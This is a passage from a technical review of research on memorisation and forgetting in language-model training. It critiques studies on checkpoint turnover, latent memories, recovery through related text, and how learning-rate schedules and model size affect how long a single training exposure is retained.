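The score can also rise because the comparison model, trained without the sample, gets worse during training, even if the main model's loss on the sample doesn't change. Ghosh and colleagues divide the difference between the two models' losses by the comparison model's loss. Suppose the main model's loss stays at 0.4, while the comparison model's loss rises from 0.8 to 1.2 as it overfits its own training data. The score then rises from (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 to (1.2 − 0.4) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.67. To avoid this, Ghosh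 and colleagues propose contextual memorisation, which uses the comparison model's lowest loss at any point in training. In the example, that score stays at 0.5.

This may have affected the results of Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, who trained for 60 passes although accuracy on new text began to fall at around the fifth. They found that the scores of 59% of RealNews documents rose throughout training, and that none declined significantly. The scores may have risen partly because the models trained without each document got worse at predicting it.

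## Samples forgotten and recovered between checkpoints

Researchers follow one sample through training by giving the same prompt to every saved checkpoint and recording whether the model completes the sample. A forgetting event occurs when the model completes the sample at one checkpoint but not at the next. A recovery occurs when the model completes a sample that it did not complete at the previous checkpoint but had completed at an earlier one. A streak is an unbroken run of checkpoints at which the model completes the sample.

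Suppose ten checkpoints give the results 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 means that the model completed the sample. The results contain three streaks of 1s, two forgetting events and two recoveries. If the researchers had saved only the even-numbered checkpoints, the results would be 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, with one forgetting event and one recovery. The counts therefore depend on how often researchers test the model, and the true number of changes is at least as high as the recorded number.

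### Forgetting events in image classifiers

The term "forgetting" comes from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), who studied image classifiers in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. They said a network forgets an image when it labels the image correctly after one update and wrongly after the next. Testing every image after every update would take too much computation, so they tested an image only when it appeared in a training batch. They called an image unforgettable if the network learned it at some point and never got it wrong afterwards.

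Harder datasets had a smaller share of unforgettable images. In MNIST, 91.7% of the handwritten digits were unforgettable in all five training runs, compared with 75.3% of the same digits with their pixels rearranged and 31.3% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 images were given random labels, the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten and none was unforgettable.

Toneva and colleagues also checked whether chance could produce these results. The number of forgetting events per image correlated at 0.89 between runs with different seeds. They then shuffled the gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, so that the updates kept a realistic size but taught the network nothing. Under these random updates, the network forgot an image at most twice and usually less than once. Frequently forgotten images also tended to be misclassified by a wide margin,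 so most of their forgetting events were not near-ties between two labels.

The obvious cause of recovery in these experiments is repetition, because the network trained on every CIFAR-10 image 200 times. A large language model typically trains on its data about once, so if it forgets a sample and later recovers it, the cause is much less clear.

### OLMo-7B at 112 checkpoints

In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) ran the most detailed test of this kind on a language model. They took the first 64 tokens of up to 500 documents from each file of OLMo's training data, then removed duplicates within this sample, which left 1,205,572 sequences. They ran the exact 32-token test on 112 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from the untrained model to the end of training, spaced 5,000 steps (about 22 billion tokens) apart.

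| Sequences that OLMo-7B completed | Number | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|
| At one or more checkpoints | 44,559 | 3.70% |
| At the final checkpoint | 26,423 | 2.19% |
| At every checkpoint except the untrained one | 1,127 | 0.09% |

A test of the final model alone would miss 18,136 sequences, or 41% of those that the model could complete at some point.

Leybzon and Kervadec compared the checkpoint at 75% of training with the checkpoints on either side to see how quickly the list of memorised samples changed.

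| At the 75% checkpoint | Completed at the next checkpoint | Lost at the next checkpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly completed | 2,409 | 2,313 | 4,722 |
| Also completed at the previous checkpoint | 17,740 | 2,225 | 19,965 |
| Total | 20,149 | 4,538 | 24,687 |

Almost a fifth of the sequences on the list (4,722) were newly completed, but the model had completed all but 129 of them before. It lost 4,538 sequences at the next checkpoint and completed all but 102 of them again before training ended.

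The turnover is concentrated in an unstable group of sequences. The model lost 49% of the newly completed sequences at the next checkpoint, but only 11% of those it had also completed at the previous one. Only 102 sequences never came back during the remaining 28 checkpoints, so almost no loss was total. But many of the other 4,436 may have returned only briefly, since a sequence with only a 20% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of 28 independent tests 99.8% of the time.

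The losses seem to grow very little with further training. Of the 24,687 sequences, the model completed 82% at the very next checkpoint, and the averages that Leybzon and Kervadec report imply that the final model completed roughly 19,900, or 81%. The 81% is an estimate, since single checkpoints stray from the average trend, but it suggests that most of the turnover is back-and-forth movement among the same sequences rather than steady erasure, which would make the losses grow over time.

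The number of streaks is consistent with this. One streak was the most common count, but most sequences had between 15 and 20. A sequence with a fixed 80% chance of passing at each of 111 trained checkpoints, independently of the other checkpoints, would have about 18 streaks. Counts this high can therefore occur without the model repeatedly erasing a text and learning it again.

### What a lost sequence looks like

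Leybzon and Kervadec read some of the model's outputs to see how much it had forgotten. Sometimes only a few words had changed, and sometimes the whole continuation had. For one marketing text, the model switched repeatedly between the true continuation, about a "trusted client base", and quite different ones. It completed this text correctly at all but one of roughly the last 32 checkpoints, and at that one the ending changed slightly. They were puzzled that thoroughly forgotten text could return, because they had seen little duplication in the data and could think of no cause other than another exposure.

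However, a small change in the model's probabilities can change the whole output. In the marketing example, the true continuation and one of its replacements differ from the first token onwards. If those two first tokens were almost equally likely, a slight shift in their probabilities could be enough to swap one continuation for the other.

Leybzon and Kervadec also tried three softer measures that count differing or matching characters, and the curves kept the same shape. This does not establish that the model forgot the samples, because the measures score the same greedy outputs, and an early swap still counts as a large loss of memorisation. The probability of the true continuation at each checkpoint would be more informative. If it stays high while the exact test alternates between pass and fail, the model has hardly forgotten anything.

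Measurement noise could account for much of the turnover. When Eichin and colleagues retested listed sequences on unchanged Pythia models, 10 to 20% failed, about the same share as OLMo-7B lost between neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers could help separate noise from the effect of particular training data by adapting a control that Toneva and colleagues used. They would apply shuffled updates of realistic size to the 75% checkpoint and count the sequences it then failed to complete. If the number were close to 4,538, almost any change to the parameters would cause similar losses, and there would be little point in looking for the text that caused each one.

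### The apparent spike at the final checkpoint

Leybzon and Kervadec report in their abstract that memorisation rates are higher early in training and at the very end. Their evidence is a graph of how many of the 26,423 sequences that the final checkpoint had memorised could be completed by each earlier checkpoint. The number rises by an average of 666 per checkpoint over the first 20% of training and by 87 per checkpoint after that. At the last checkpoint it jumps by 4,177.

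This jump comes from how the sequences were selected. The final checkpoint completes all 26,423 because they were chosen on that basis, while every other checkpoint fails on some of the unstable ones. Suppose a model always completes 20,000 stable sequences and has an even chance of completing each of 12,000 unstable ones. Every checkpoint then completes about 26,000. Of the 26,000 that the last checkpoint completes, the previous checkpoint completes the 20,000 stable sequences and about half of the 6,000 unstable ones, or 23,000 in total. A graph of these sequences would show a jump of 3,000 even though the model's chance of completing each one has not changed.

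Leybzon and Kervadec found that the spike moved to the 75% checkpoint when they selected the sequences that checkpoint completed, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the last checkpoint was not special. The totals are also evidence against a real jump of 4,177 sequences at the last checkpoint. The model completed 24,687 sequences at 75% of training and 26,423 at the end, a rise of 1,736 over 28 checkpoints, so the total would have had to fall substantially just before such a jump.

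The same selection explains why more than half of the final streaks begin in the last 10% of training. An unstable sequence is on the final list only if it is in a streak when training ends, and because its streaks are short, that streak must have begun shortly before.

Leybzon and Kervadec also report that the number of newly memorised sequences per checkpoint stays nearly constant while the number of forgotten ones rises. They conclude that the model gains more memorised sequences overall early in training because it forgets fewer. But these are counts, not rates, and a model can only forget sequences it has already memorised. It had memorised 3,096 sequences at the first trained checkpoint and 24,687 at 75% of training, so at a constant rate of forgetting it would forget about eight times as many at the later point.

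### Do early memories crystallise?

The sequences that OLMo-7B completed first were unusually stable. Of the 3,096 it completed at step 5,000, the final model failed on only 188 (6%). OLMo-7B completed 1,503 of them (49%) at every checkpoint in the last 80% of training. This share was lower for sequences completed at later checkpoints, and it levelled off at around 20% within the first ten checkpoints. Leybzon and Kervadec say that early memories "crystallise" in the parameters, and take this as evidence that the order of the training data strongly affects what a model memorises.

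The stability is real, but it does not show that models retain a text because they trained on it early. Models can complete easy sequences first, and those sequences remain easy afterwards. For example, a licence with thousands of copies in the training data appears within the first few steps and keeps appearing until the end of training. Leybzon and Kervadec could not separate the effect of timing from that of ease because they could not find OLMo's data order, so they did not know when the model trained on each sequence.

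At step 5,000, about 1% of the way through training, the model could already complete 2,908 of the 26,423 sequences it had memorised by the end of training. A rough calculation suggests that it had not yet reached most of those 2,908 in the training data. If OLMo's shuffled data placed the 26,423 sequences at random, the model would have reached fewer than 300 of them by then.

The same problem affects the finding that the model first completed half of the final list, about 13,200 sequences, within 6% of training. If the data were shuffled, the model would have trained on fewer than 2,000 of the listed sequences by then, so it would have completed more than 11,000 before training on the sampled documents themselves. Alternatively, the model memorised about 18% of the sampled documents it trained on in that early period and only about 1% of the rest. Biderman and colleagues cite an earlier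 Pythia result that a sequence's position in the training order had no effect on whether the model memorised it, so a difference this large seems unlikely.

Forgotten samples are most likely recovered because the model sees copies of them elsewhere in the data. Leybzon and Kervadec found that only 0.2% of their sample was duplicated and inferred that duplication in the corpus was low, but a small sample cannot establish this. If it contained one in every 1,000 documents, a sampled text with 50 copies in the corpus would appear only once in the sample 95% of the time. Document openings are also likely to contain standard headers and notices, which a model can complete from near-copies.

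Evidence from Pythia supports this explanation. According to *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, 94% of the sequences that Pythia 6.9B memorised occur at least once in every five million training examples. At that frequency, a copy would on average appear within the first 3.4% of training. Of the remaining 6%, the study manually classed 54% as templates, 21% as variants of other texts, 17% as repeating or counting patterns and 8% as combinations of common phrases. The model could already produce some of these sequences at checkpoints saved before they appeared in training.

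Eichin and colleagues found what they interpret as an even earlier sign of memorisation in Pythia 1B. By step 1,000, the model had a lower loss on recollected sequences, which have at most five exact copies, than on comparable sequences it never memorised. But step 1,000 is only 0.7% of the way through training. If the copies are randomly placed, there is at most a 3.4% chance that the model had trained on any copy of a given sequence by then. For most of these sequences, the lower loss must come from near-copies or from the sequences being easier to predict.

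Leybzon and Kervadec did have the data order for their second model, Pythia 6.9B. They drew about 10,500 sequences from each of 100 segments of the training run and found the same trends, but weaker. However, they repeated the OLMo graphs without separating the sequences by their position in that order. A direct test would count how many sequences each checkpoint completes before and after training on them. If early memories were stable because they formed early, that stability should appear among sequences that the model trained on early and could not complete beforehand. Controlled insertion gives little reason to expect this. Wei and colleagues found that, at the end of training, models remember text inserted only early less well than text inserted late.

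### Checkpoints as predictors in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown positions by using only the first 23 million sequences of Pythia's training run. Every checkpoint they tested had already trained on all of these. They then treated each checkpoint as a predictor of the final model and calculated its precision and recall, as they had done with smaller models.

The precision and recall below are the published values for Pythia 12B. The last three columns convert them into counts per 1,000 sequences memorised by the final model.

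| Sequences trained on | Precision | Recall | Memorised at the checkpoint | Lost by the end | Gained by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 0.918 | 0.500 | 545 | 45 | 500 |
| 44 million | 0.915 | 0.575 | 628 | 53 | 425 |
| 65 million | 0.913 | 0.641 | 702 | 61 | 359 |
| 85 million | 0.911 | 0.711 | 780 | 69 | 289 |
| 105 million | 0.916 | 0.809 | 883 | 74 | 191 |
| 126 million | 0.943 | 0.916 | 971 | 55 | 84 |

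Among the sequences that the 12B model had trained on by the earliest checkpoint, it could then complete only half of those it had memorised by the end of training. Some of the later gains surely came from further copies, because the Pile contains many duplicates, and others may have come from the model's growing general ability. By the end, the model had lost only 8% of the sequences it had memorised at the first checkpoint. The values for the 6.9B model are almost the same.

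That loss is less than half the 18% that OLMo-7B lost over a single 5,000-step interval. The two studies differ in model, data and choice of sequences. Pythia's memorised text may be more stable because much of it has many copies, whereas OLMo's developers deduplicated their data extensively. The rapid turnover in OLMo-7B is therefore not a general property of language models.

An earlier draft by Biderman and colleagues gave much higher recall for the checkpoints. The published version attributes those values to an error in the analysis code, corrects them, and concludes instead that a partly trained model is a poor guide to what the finished model will not memorise. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, does not fully reflect the correction. It states that the 2023 study showed that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorisation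 better than smaller, fully trained models do.

The corrected values support this for precision but not for recall. Training the 12B model on 85 million sequences takes about 58% of the computation needed to train it fully, and fully training the 6.9B model takes about 57% of that same amount. The partly trained 12B model has higher precision than the 6.9B model (0.911 compared with 0.884) but lower recall (0.711 compared with 0.795), and recall matters more to a developer who wants to rule out memorisation. The comparison is approximate because the checkpoint values cover only the first 23 million sequences, while the values for smaller models cover all of them.

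### Latent memories

A model might also retain a text in its parameters without being able to produce it at a given checkpoint. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens even with text that a model has trained on only once. They call such a text a latent memory if the model seems not to have memorised it but later produces it without training on it again.

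They worked mainly with Pythia 1B, using checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 43,000, and repeated part of the analysis on a second open model, Amber-7B. To find texts with a single exposure, they used deduplicated training data and searched it for repeats. Another training sequence counted as a repeat if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the 64-token continuation they were testing. They also required high complexity, which they measured by compressing the text with a standard program:

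complexity = compressed length ÷ original length

Their main analysis used only texts with a complexity above 0.8, to exclude repeated patterns and number sequences, which a model can continue without having memorised them.

They scored the model's output by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A distance of 0 is an exact match. Unlike a position-by-position score, edit distance does not penalise all the text after an inserted word. They counted a sequence as latent if its distance was above 50 at step 10,000 and fell below 10 within the next 10,000 steps.

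To look for hidden traces, Duan and colleagues made 200 copies of the model at step 10,000, added a little random noise to every parameter of each copy, and kept the best of the 200 completions. Many latent sequences reappeared. Sequences that the model had trained on but never memorised did not, and neither did sequences it had not yet reached. These two groups also had 200 attempts each, so luck alone cannot explain the difference. The model at step 10,000 also had a much lower loss on the latent sequences, and the researchers propose using this to detect them.

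### Could noise and ordinary text explain them?

Near-ties between tokens could explain why the model forgets the sequences and later recovers them. One wrong token near the start can produce a distance above 50, so even a distance that large could come from a near-tie. If near-ties are the cause, adding noise to the parameters would sometimes put the correct token back in first place, which is what the experiment found.

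Duan and colleagues also tried to recover the sequences without changing the parameters. They sampled 200 continuations at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, but this did not reliably work. The result is evidence against the idea that the model was nearly certain of every token except one, where two candidates were almost tied. If every token had a 95% chance of coming out right, 200 samples would almost certainly include one with all 64 correct. At 80% per token, the chance is less than one in a million per sample. A noisy copy of the model can still succeed with greedy decoding, because each correct token only has to rank first. The sampling test therefore does not rule out that the model's preferences were weak at several tokens.

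Noise cannot explain why the correct tokens ranked close to first. Either the model had memorised the text or it could predict it for some other reason, and comparing the groups cannot distinguish between these explanations. The team selected the latent sequences because the model later came close to completing them, but did not select the unseen sequences this way. The latent group will therefore contain more text that is easy to predict from other data. This would lower the group's loss and make its sequences easier to recover with noise, even if the model had never trained on them.

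A fairer comparison would use sequences whose distance also falls from above 50 to below 10, but before the model trains on them. If these are as common as latent sequences and reappear as easily under noise, the effect does not depend on the single exposure. If they are rare, the case for latent memories is much stronger.

The published examples give some reason to suspect ordinary text. One is a chat bot's standard message directing Spanish speakers to another channel, and another is a blog disclaimer telling readers to verify product claims with the manufacturer. Both look like texts with many variants. A changed user name or website address can break a shared run before it reaches 30 tokens, so the search for repeats could miss such variants. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, models could still complete some sequences after a filter removed training texts that shared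 runs of 20 tokens with them. The complexity filter would not catch the variants either, because it measures repetition within a text, not how common the text is elsewhere.

Duan and colleagues offer the stability of the edit distances as further evidence. The distances moved up and down with no overall trend, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they followed a random walk, in which independent changes accumulate. The test assumes that the variance across sequences grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, but the distances already differed widely between sequences at the first checkpoint. If the initial variance is 100 and each interval adds 4, a true random walk has a variance of 144 at the twelfth checkpoint, whereas under the test's assumption it would be 1,200. The test would therefore reject a random walk even if the distances followed one. Most of the sequences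 were also unmemorised throughout, so their stability is little evidence of how memories persist.

A single exposure also seems unlikely as the default explanation for exact recall of 64 tokens in models of this size. In the insertion experiments in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Pythia 6.9B could reproduce only about 12 tokens of a new text after training on it once, even with batches an eighth of the normal size. This does not rule out that one exposure leaves a faint trace that later training strengthens.

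### Recovery through related text

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested what causes a model to recover a forgotten sample. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5B parameters) on text in which they had inserted email addresses, once each. Before training, they checked that the model did not already produce these addresses. At every 10% of the training run, they gave the model 25,000 random prompts and searched its outputs for the addresses.

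The model repeatedly stopped producing addresses and then produced them again later. It also produced some for the first time well after training on them, which the team calls assisted memorisation. Late in training, this was more common than producing an address straight after training on it.

Borkar and colleagues tested whether such an address would have become extractable anyway by retraining the model over the relevant period with different data, seven times for each of four addresses. On average, the addresses became extractable in only 36% of these trials. In a larger experiment, they kept the data but removed every passage containing the names in the affected addresses. Of the 177 addresses that had become extractable late, only ten still did. Some of the others might have been lost after any change to the data, but the 94% loss is well above the 64% loss when the data was replaced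 altogether.

Later text that shares a name with an address can therefore make the address extractable without repeating it. The same process could bring back sequences in OLMo and Pythia, where related text is common in the training data. However, the model may be constructing the address rather than recalling a stored copy, by combining a person's name from one passage with a company's address format from others. Repeating the experiment without the original address in the training data would show how often this happens.

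## How long a sample is retained after the model sees it

To measure how long the effect of one exposure lasts, researchers need to know when the model trained on the sample and how well it could already predict it. Comparing which samples are memorised at different checkpoints is not enough, because the model may have trained on other copies in between. Some teams insert new text at a chosen step, while others look up the position of ordinary text in the published data order.

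### A single exposure and a floor

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125M to 13B parameters on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. At a chosen checkpoint, they trained a model once on a batch of held-out text, then resumed normal training and kept testing it on that batch. The model's score on the batch fell quickly at first and then levelled off. They call the lowest score the forgetting baseline, and it was higher for larger models.

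In the 125M model, inserting the batch after 14, 39 or 63 passes through the training data changed this floor by only about 0.001. Training on the batch several times in a row raised the floor by about 0.01, but repeating it at intervals made almost no difference.

The score is per-token accuracy given the true preceding text. This is a much easier test than extractability, because the true text replaces each wrong guess before the model predicts the next token. A model can get 60% of the tokens right without ever getting 32 in a row.

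The score also includes tokens that the model would have predicted without training on the batch. Suppose a small model ranks the correct token first 35% of the time in unseen text and levels off at 37% on the inserted batch, while a large model has 45% and 46%. The large model has the higher floor, but it retains a gain of only one percentage point from the batch, compared with two for the small model. A higher floor alone therefore cannot establish Tirumala and colleagues' conclusion that larger models forget less, because larger models also predict unseen text better.

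### Memorisation profiles in Pythia

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* corrects for this with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It compares how much a model improves on the sequences in a training batch with how much it improves over the same period on held-out sequences. The measure is log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a whole sequence. Values closer to zero are better. Here is an example with invented numbers:

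| | Before the training step | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences in the batch | −5,000 | −4,960 | +40 |
| Held-out sequences | −5,100 | −5,090 | +10 |

The model would presumably have improved by 10 on the batch without training on it, so the estimated effect of the exposure is 40 − 10 = 30. Comparing only the two values after the step would give 130, mostly because the batch was easier to begin with.

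The method assumes that, without the exposure, both groups would have improved equally on average. Random shuffling of the data makes this plausible for a group of sequences but not for any single sequence, so the method gives only the average effect for a batch.

Repeating the calculation for every batch and every later checkpoint gives a table called a memorisation profile. The team built one for each deduplicated Pythia model it tested, using 100 sequences from every 1,000 training steps and 2,000 held-out sequences. The main analysis stops at step 95,000, when the first pass through the deduplicated data ends.

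In each model, training on a batch had a larger immediate effect early in training than late, and the size of this effect followed the learning rate. Much of the effect then faded, and the average stopped falling about 25,000 steps (52 billion tokens) after exposure. By step 95,000, the effect of many batches was no longer statistically detectable, and the most recent batches had the strongest remaining effects. Larger models showed stronger effects at every stage, and the 70M model showed no lasting effect.

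The profile of the 12B model correlated well with that of the 410M model, but less well with those of the 70M and 160M models, whose training may have been unstable. A correlation compares only the pattern of effects, so it would still be perfect if every effect in the 12B model were three times as large as in the 410M model. A small model can therefore help forecast when a larger one will memorise most strongly, although Biderman and colleagues found that it does not memorise many of the sequences that the larger model does.

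### What remains when insertions stop

In Hubble, Wei and colleagues controlled when models saw the inserted texts. They trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens each and restricted the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them, and intermediate checkpoints showed the effect fading once the insertions stopped. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the final model memorised more than one that had received them throughout training.

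In the last comparison, fitting all the copies into a quarter of training also puts them closer together, so recency may not explain the whole increase. A finding of "no memorisation" also depends on the test used. In the main 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage produced a measurable drop in loss, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only with 16 or more.

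Wei and colleagues compared model sizes only in their main runs, where the insertions continued throughout training. When both models were trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8B model memorised more than the 1B model from the same number of copies on every task, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. These runs show how much each model had memorised by the end of training, but not which one forgets faster, because all six models used to study timing have 1B parameters.

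### One copy followed through OLMo 2

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to measuring how the effect of a single exposure fades. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, a stage of 23,852 updates in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the passages that these documents replaced, so it served as a control that had never seen the inserted documents.

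For each document, they took the difference in average log-likelihood per token between their model and the twin, then subtracted the same difference for the document's partner. They subtracted it because the model also improved on documents that resembled the inserted ones. Its log-likelihood rose by 0.042 per token on arXiv papers it had never trained on, almost twice the additional 0.023 from inserting an arXiv paper once.

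Among the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents where one document in each pair was inserted once, the average effect at the end of training was 0.0221 per token. This small change makes a 32-token continuation about twice as likely (e^(32 × 0.0221)), which doesn't matter in practice if its original probability was one in a billion. With 32 copies, the effect on arXiv papers reached 0.726 per token, which makes an average continuation of that length about 12 billion times as likely. The per-token effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, but the chance of exact reproduction grows far faster because the gains multiply across tokens.

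The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation between pairs larger than the average effect. Even a test that compared each document with its partner identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones.

A look at the final model alone suggests that it forgot nothing. Documents inserted near the start of the stage had left about as large an effect as documents inserted near the end. The intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 updates, tell a different story. The effect was close to zero before each insertion, jumped afterwards and then declined:

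| When the team inserted the document | Peak effect per token | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Early documents had almost four times the peak effect of late documents but lost most of it, whereas late documents kept most of their smaller effect. The first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 updates later on average, so the true peaks are higher and the shares retained are upper limits.

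After this stage, Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and 89% of the average effect remained. The pace of forgetting therefore differs between kinds of later training.

### Why early and late copies leave the same trace

The learning rate affects retention in two ways. A higher rate when the model sees a sample moves the parameters further towards that text, so the model learns more from it. A higher rate afterwards causes larger updates on other text, which erode what the model learned. If the learning rate falls during training, the model therefore learns more from an early sample than from a late one, but later updates also erode more of what it learned from the early one.

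A simplified calculation shows how the schedule determines the result. Suppose that the immediate effect is proportional to the learning rate and that erosion depends on the learning rate added up over the rest of training:

remaining effect = rate at exposure × e^(−3 × sum of later rates)

The peak rate and the length of training both equal 1. With the factor of 3, a falling schedule retains 22% of the effect of the first sample, close to the 21% in OLMo 2.

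| Point in training at exposure | Constant learning rate | Rate falling steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.10 |

With a constant rate, later is always stronger. With a falling rate, the first and last samples leave less than those in the middle.

The OLMo 2 results hint at the same hump. The final effect averaged 0.0221 over all insertion times, compared with 0.018 at either end, so documents inserted in between must have kept a larger effect. The final effect also rose slightly with later insertion over the first 90% of the stage. The measured hump is flatter than the calculated one. The learning rate was about ten times higher for the early group than for the late group, but the early group's measured peak was only four times as high. This may be partly because the early documents had already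 lost some of their effect before the first measurement.

Experiments with different learning-rate schedules support both parts of the explanation. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that, under a fixed learning rate, the samples a model trained on last are the easiest to identify as training data. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve, the easiest samples to identify are ones the model saw before the end of training. Shuffling the order of the data partitions did not change these patterns, so differences between the texts do not explain them.

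*Octen-WebGR* (2026) separates how much a model learns from a sample at exposure from how much it later forgets. Its language models learn to answer a search query with the identifier of a web page. Two runs used the same query–page pairs in the same order, and their learning rates after exposure had almost the same sum. Accuracy on the affected pages rose by 6.2 percentage points in the run where the learning rate at exposure was 79% of its peak, and by 0.3 points in the run where it was 35%. Pairs followed by 5,900 steps at low learning rates were retained as well as pairs followed by far fewer steps, so the number of steps since exposure is a poor predictor of forgetting.

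Most large models also train with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so gradually removes the contribution of old updates. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found that this helps determine which part of training a model retains best. They took finished models of 111M to 3.9B parameters and measured their loss on every batch in the order of training. The shape of the resulting curve depended on the learning-rate schedule and on a quantity they call the timescale:

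timescale = batch size ÷ (peak learning rate × weight decay × total training tokens)

This timescale is roughly the fraction of training over which the final parameters average past updates. A longer timescale moves the best-retained point earlier. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, a 610M model best retained the batches from just before the drop. Bergsma and colleagues then trained ten models, each with five billion tokens of code-heavy data placed in a different tenth of training. The model that received the data where the curve was lowest did best on new code-heavy text. Forgetting does not depend on weight decay alone, however, since the *Octen-WebGR* models were trained without it and still forgot.

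### How fast the effect fades

A model forgets a sample gradually, so no single retention period applies. Banaei and colleagues pooled all their insertions and found that 68% of the peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Each update used about 2.1 million tokens, so the last interval corresponds to 25 to 34 billion tokens.

A much smaller model forgot sooner. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100M model on 500 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. At several checkpoints, they compared its loss on text it had seen at various earlier points with its loss on text it had not yet seen. The advantage for seen text peaked about 0.15 billion tokens after exposure and had largely disappeared between one and five billion. With model size and training settings fixed, this retention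 curve was the same for checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens, even though the model became far more capable over that span.

Model size may not explain why samples were retained for a few billion tokens in one experiment and more than 25 billion in the other, because the experiments also differ in learning rate, batch size and how they measure retention. Forgetting in the *Octen-WebGR* models followed the sum of the learning rates over all steps, regardless of the number of samples per step, so a model trained with larger batches sees more text for the same amount of forgetting.

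It is less clear whether the decline ever stops. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) report that the forgetting of facts follows a power law in the number of training steps, so retention falls more and more slowly but never levels off. The OLMo 2 figures fall more slowly than they would with a fixed half-life, but faster than a single power law fitted to the first two intervals would predict. They cannot show whether the decline stops, because only documents inserted early have the longest intervals, and those documents also went through the highest learning rates. The levelling-off in the Pythia profiles has the same weakness, since it may reflect a change in which samples contribute to the average. It may also be a very slow decline.

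Pythia and OLMo models tend to give higher likelihoods to text they saw later in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this tendency to compare more than 40 fine-tuned versions of these models with their originals. They correlated each fine-tuned model's likelihoods with the order in which the original model saw the texts. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a correlation in an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. The likelihoods of individual texts were noisy, so the order could be detected only across many texts.

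### Whether larger models retain more

The comparison between model sizes depends on whether retention is measured as the amount of the initial gain that remains or as the share. Suppose one exposure raises the log-likelihood of a sequence by 10 in a small model and by 30 in a large one, and both later lose 80% of that gain. The large model retains 6 and the small one 2, although both retain the same share. If a study can detect only effects above 4, the small model will seem to have forgotten everything.

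The Pythia profiles are clear evidence that larger models retain more memorisation in absolute terms. They are weaker evidence that larger models retain a larger share of the initial effect, because the larger models also had stronger effects at first, and effects stop being statistically significant once they become small enough. The larger Pythia models also had lower peak learning rates, from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B, which may have slowed forgetting. However, learning rates are hard to compare between sizes, since larger models usually need lower ones.

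*Octen-WebGR* removes this difference, because its five models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, trained at the same rate and saw each pair exactly twice. In the experiment with eight million pages, training reduced the loss per pair by 1.5 in the 0.6B model, 3.7 in the 4B model and 5.5 in the 14B model, so larger models evidently learned more from each exposure. But after a fixed amount of further training, the 0.6B model retained 67 to 72% of its gain on the first part of each page's identifier, and the 4B model retained 65 to 66%. The 4B model kept a larger gain only because it had learned more to begin with. This retention result covers one task and two model sizes, and the pairs are much shorter than ordinary documents.

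On ordinary text, Bergsma and colleagues found that retention curves had nearly the same shape in a 111M and a 3.3B model when the timescale and the number of training tokens per parameter matched. The drop in loss on well-retained batches was also about the same size in both models, but it shrank when they trained a model on more tokens per parameter.

This helps explain why size seems to matter so much in Pythia. All Pythia models trained on the same data, so by the end of the first pass the 70M model had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter and the 12B model only 17. If the 70M model had trained on less data, its traces might have looked more like the 12B model's. When a developer trains on a fixed dataset, though, a larger model still retains more.

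Some evidence suggests that size affects the share as well. In a simplified setting with artificial data, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps between exposures. Narrow models lost what they had learned each time, while wider ones kept it and built on it. However, these were general tasks that recurred throughout training, not single texts.

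Results for fine-tuning are less consistent. *TRAP* reports no consistent effect of model size when each model stops training at the point where it does best on held-out data. The larger models that seemed to memorise less had been trained at a lower learning rate.

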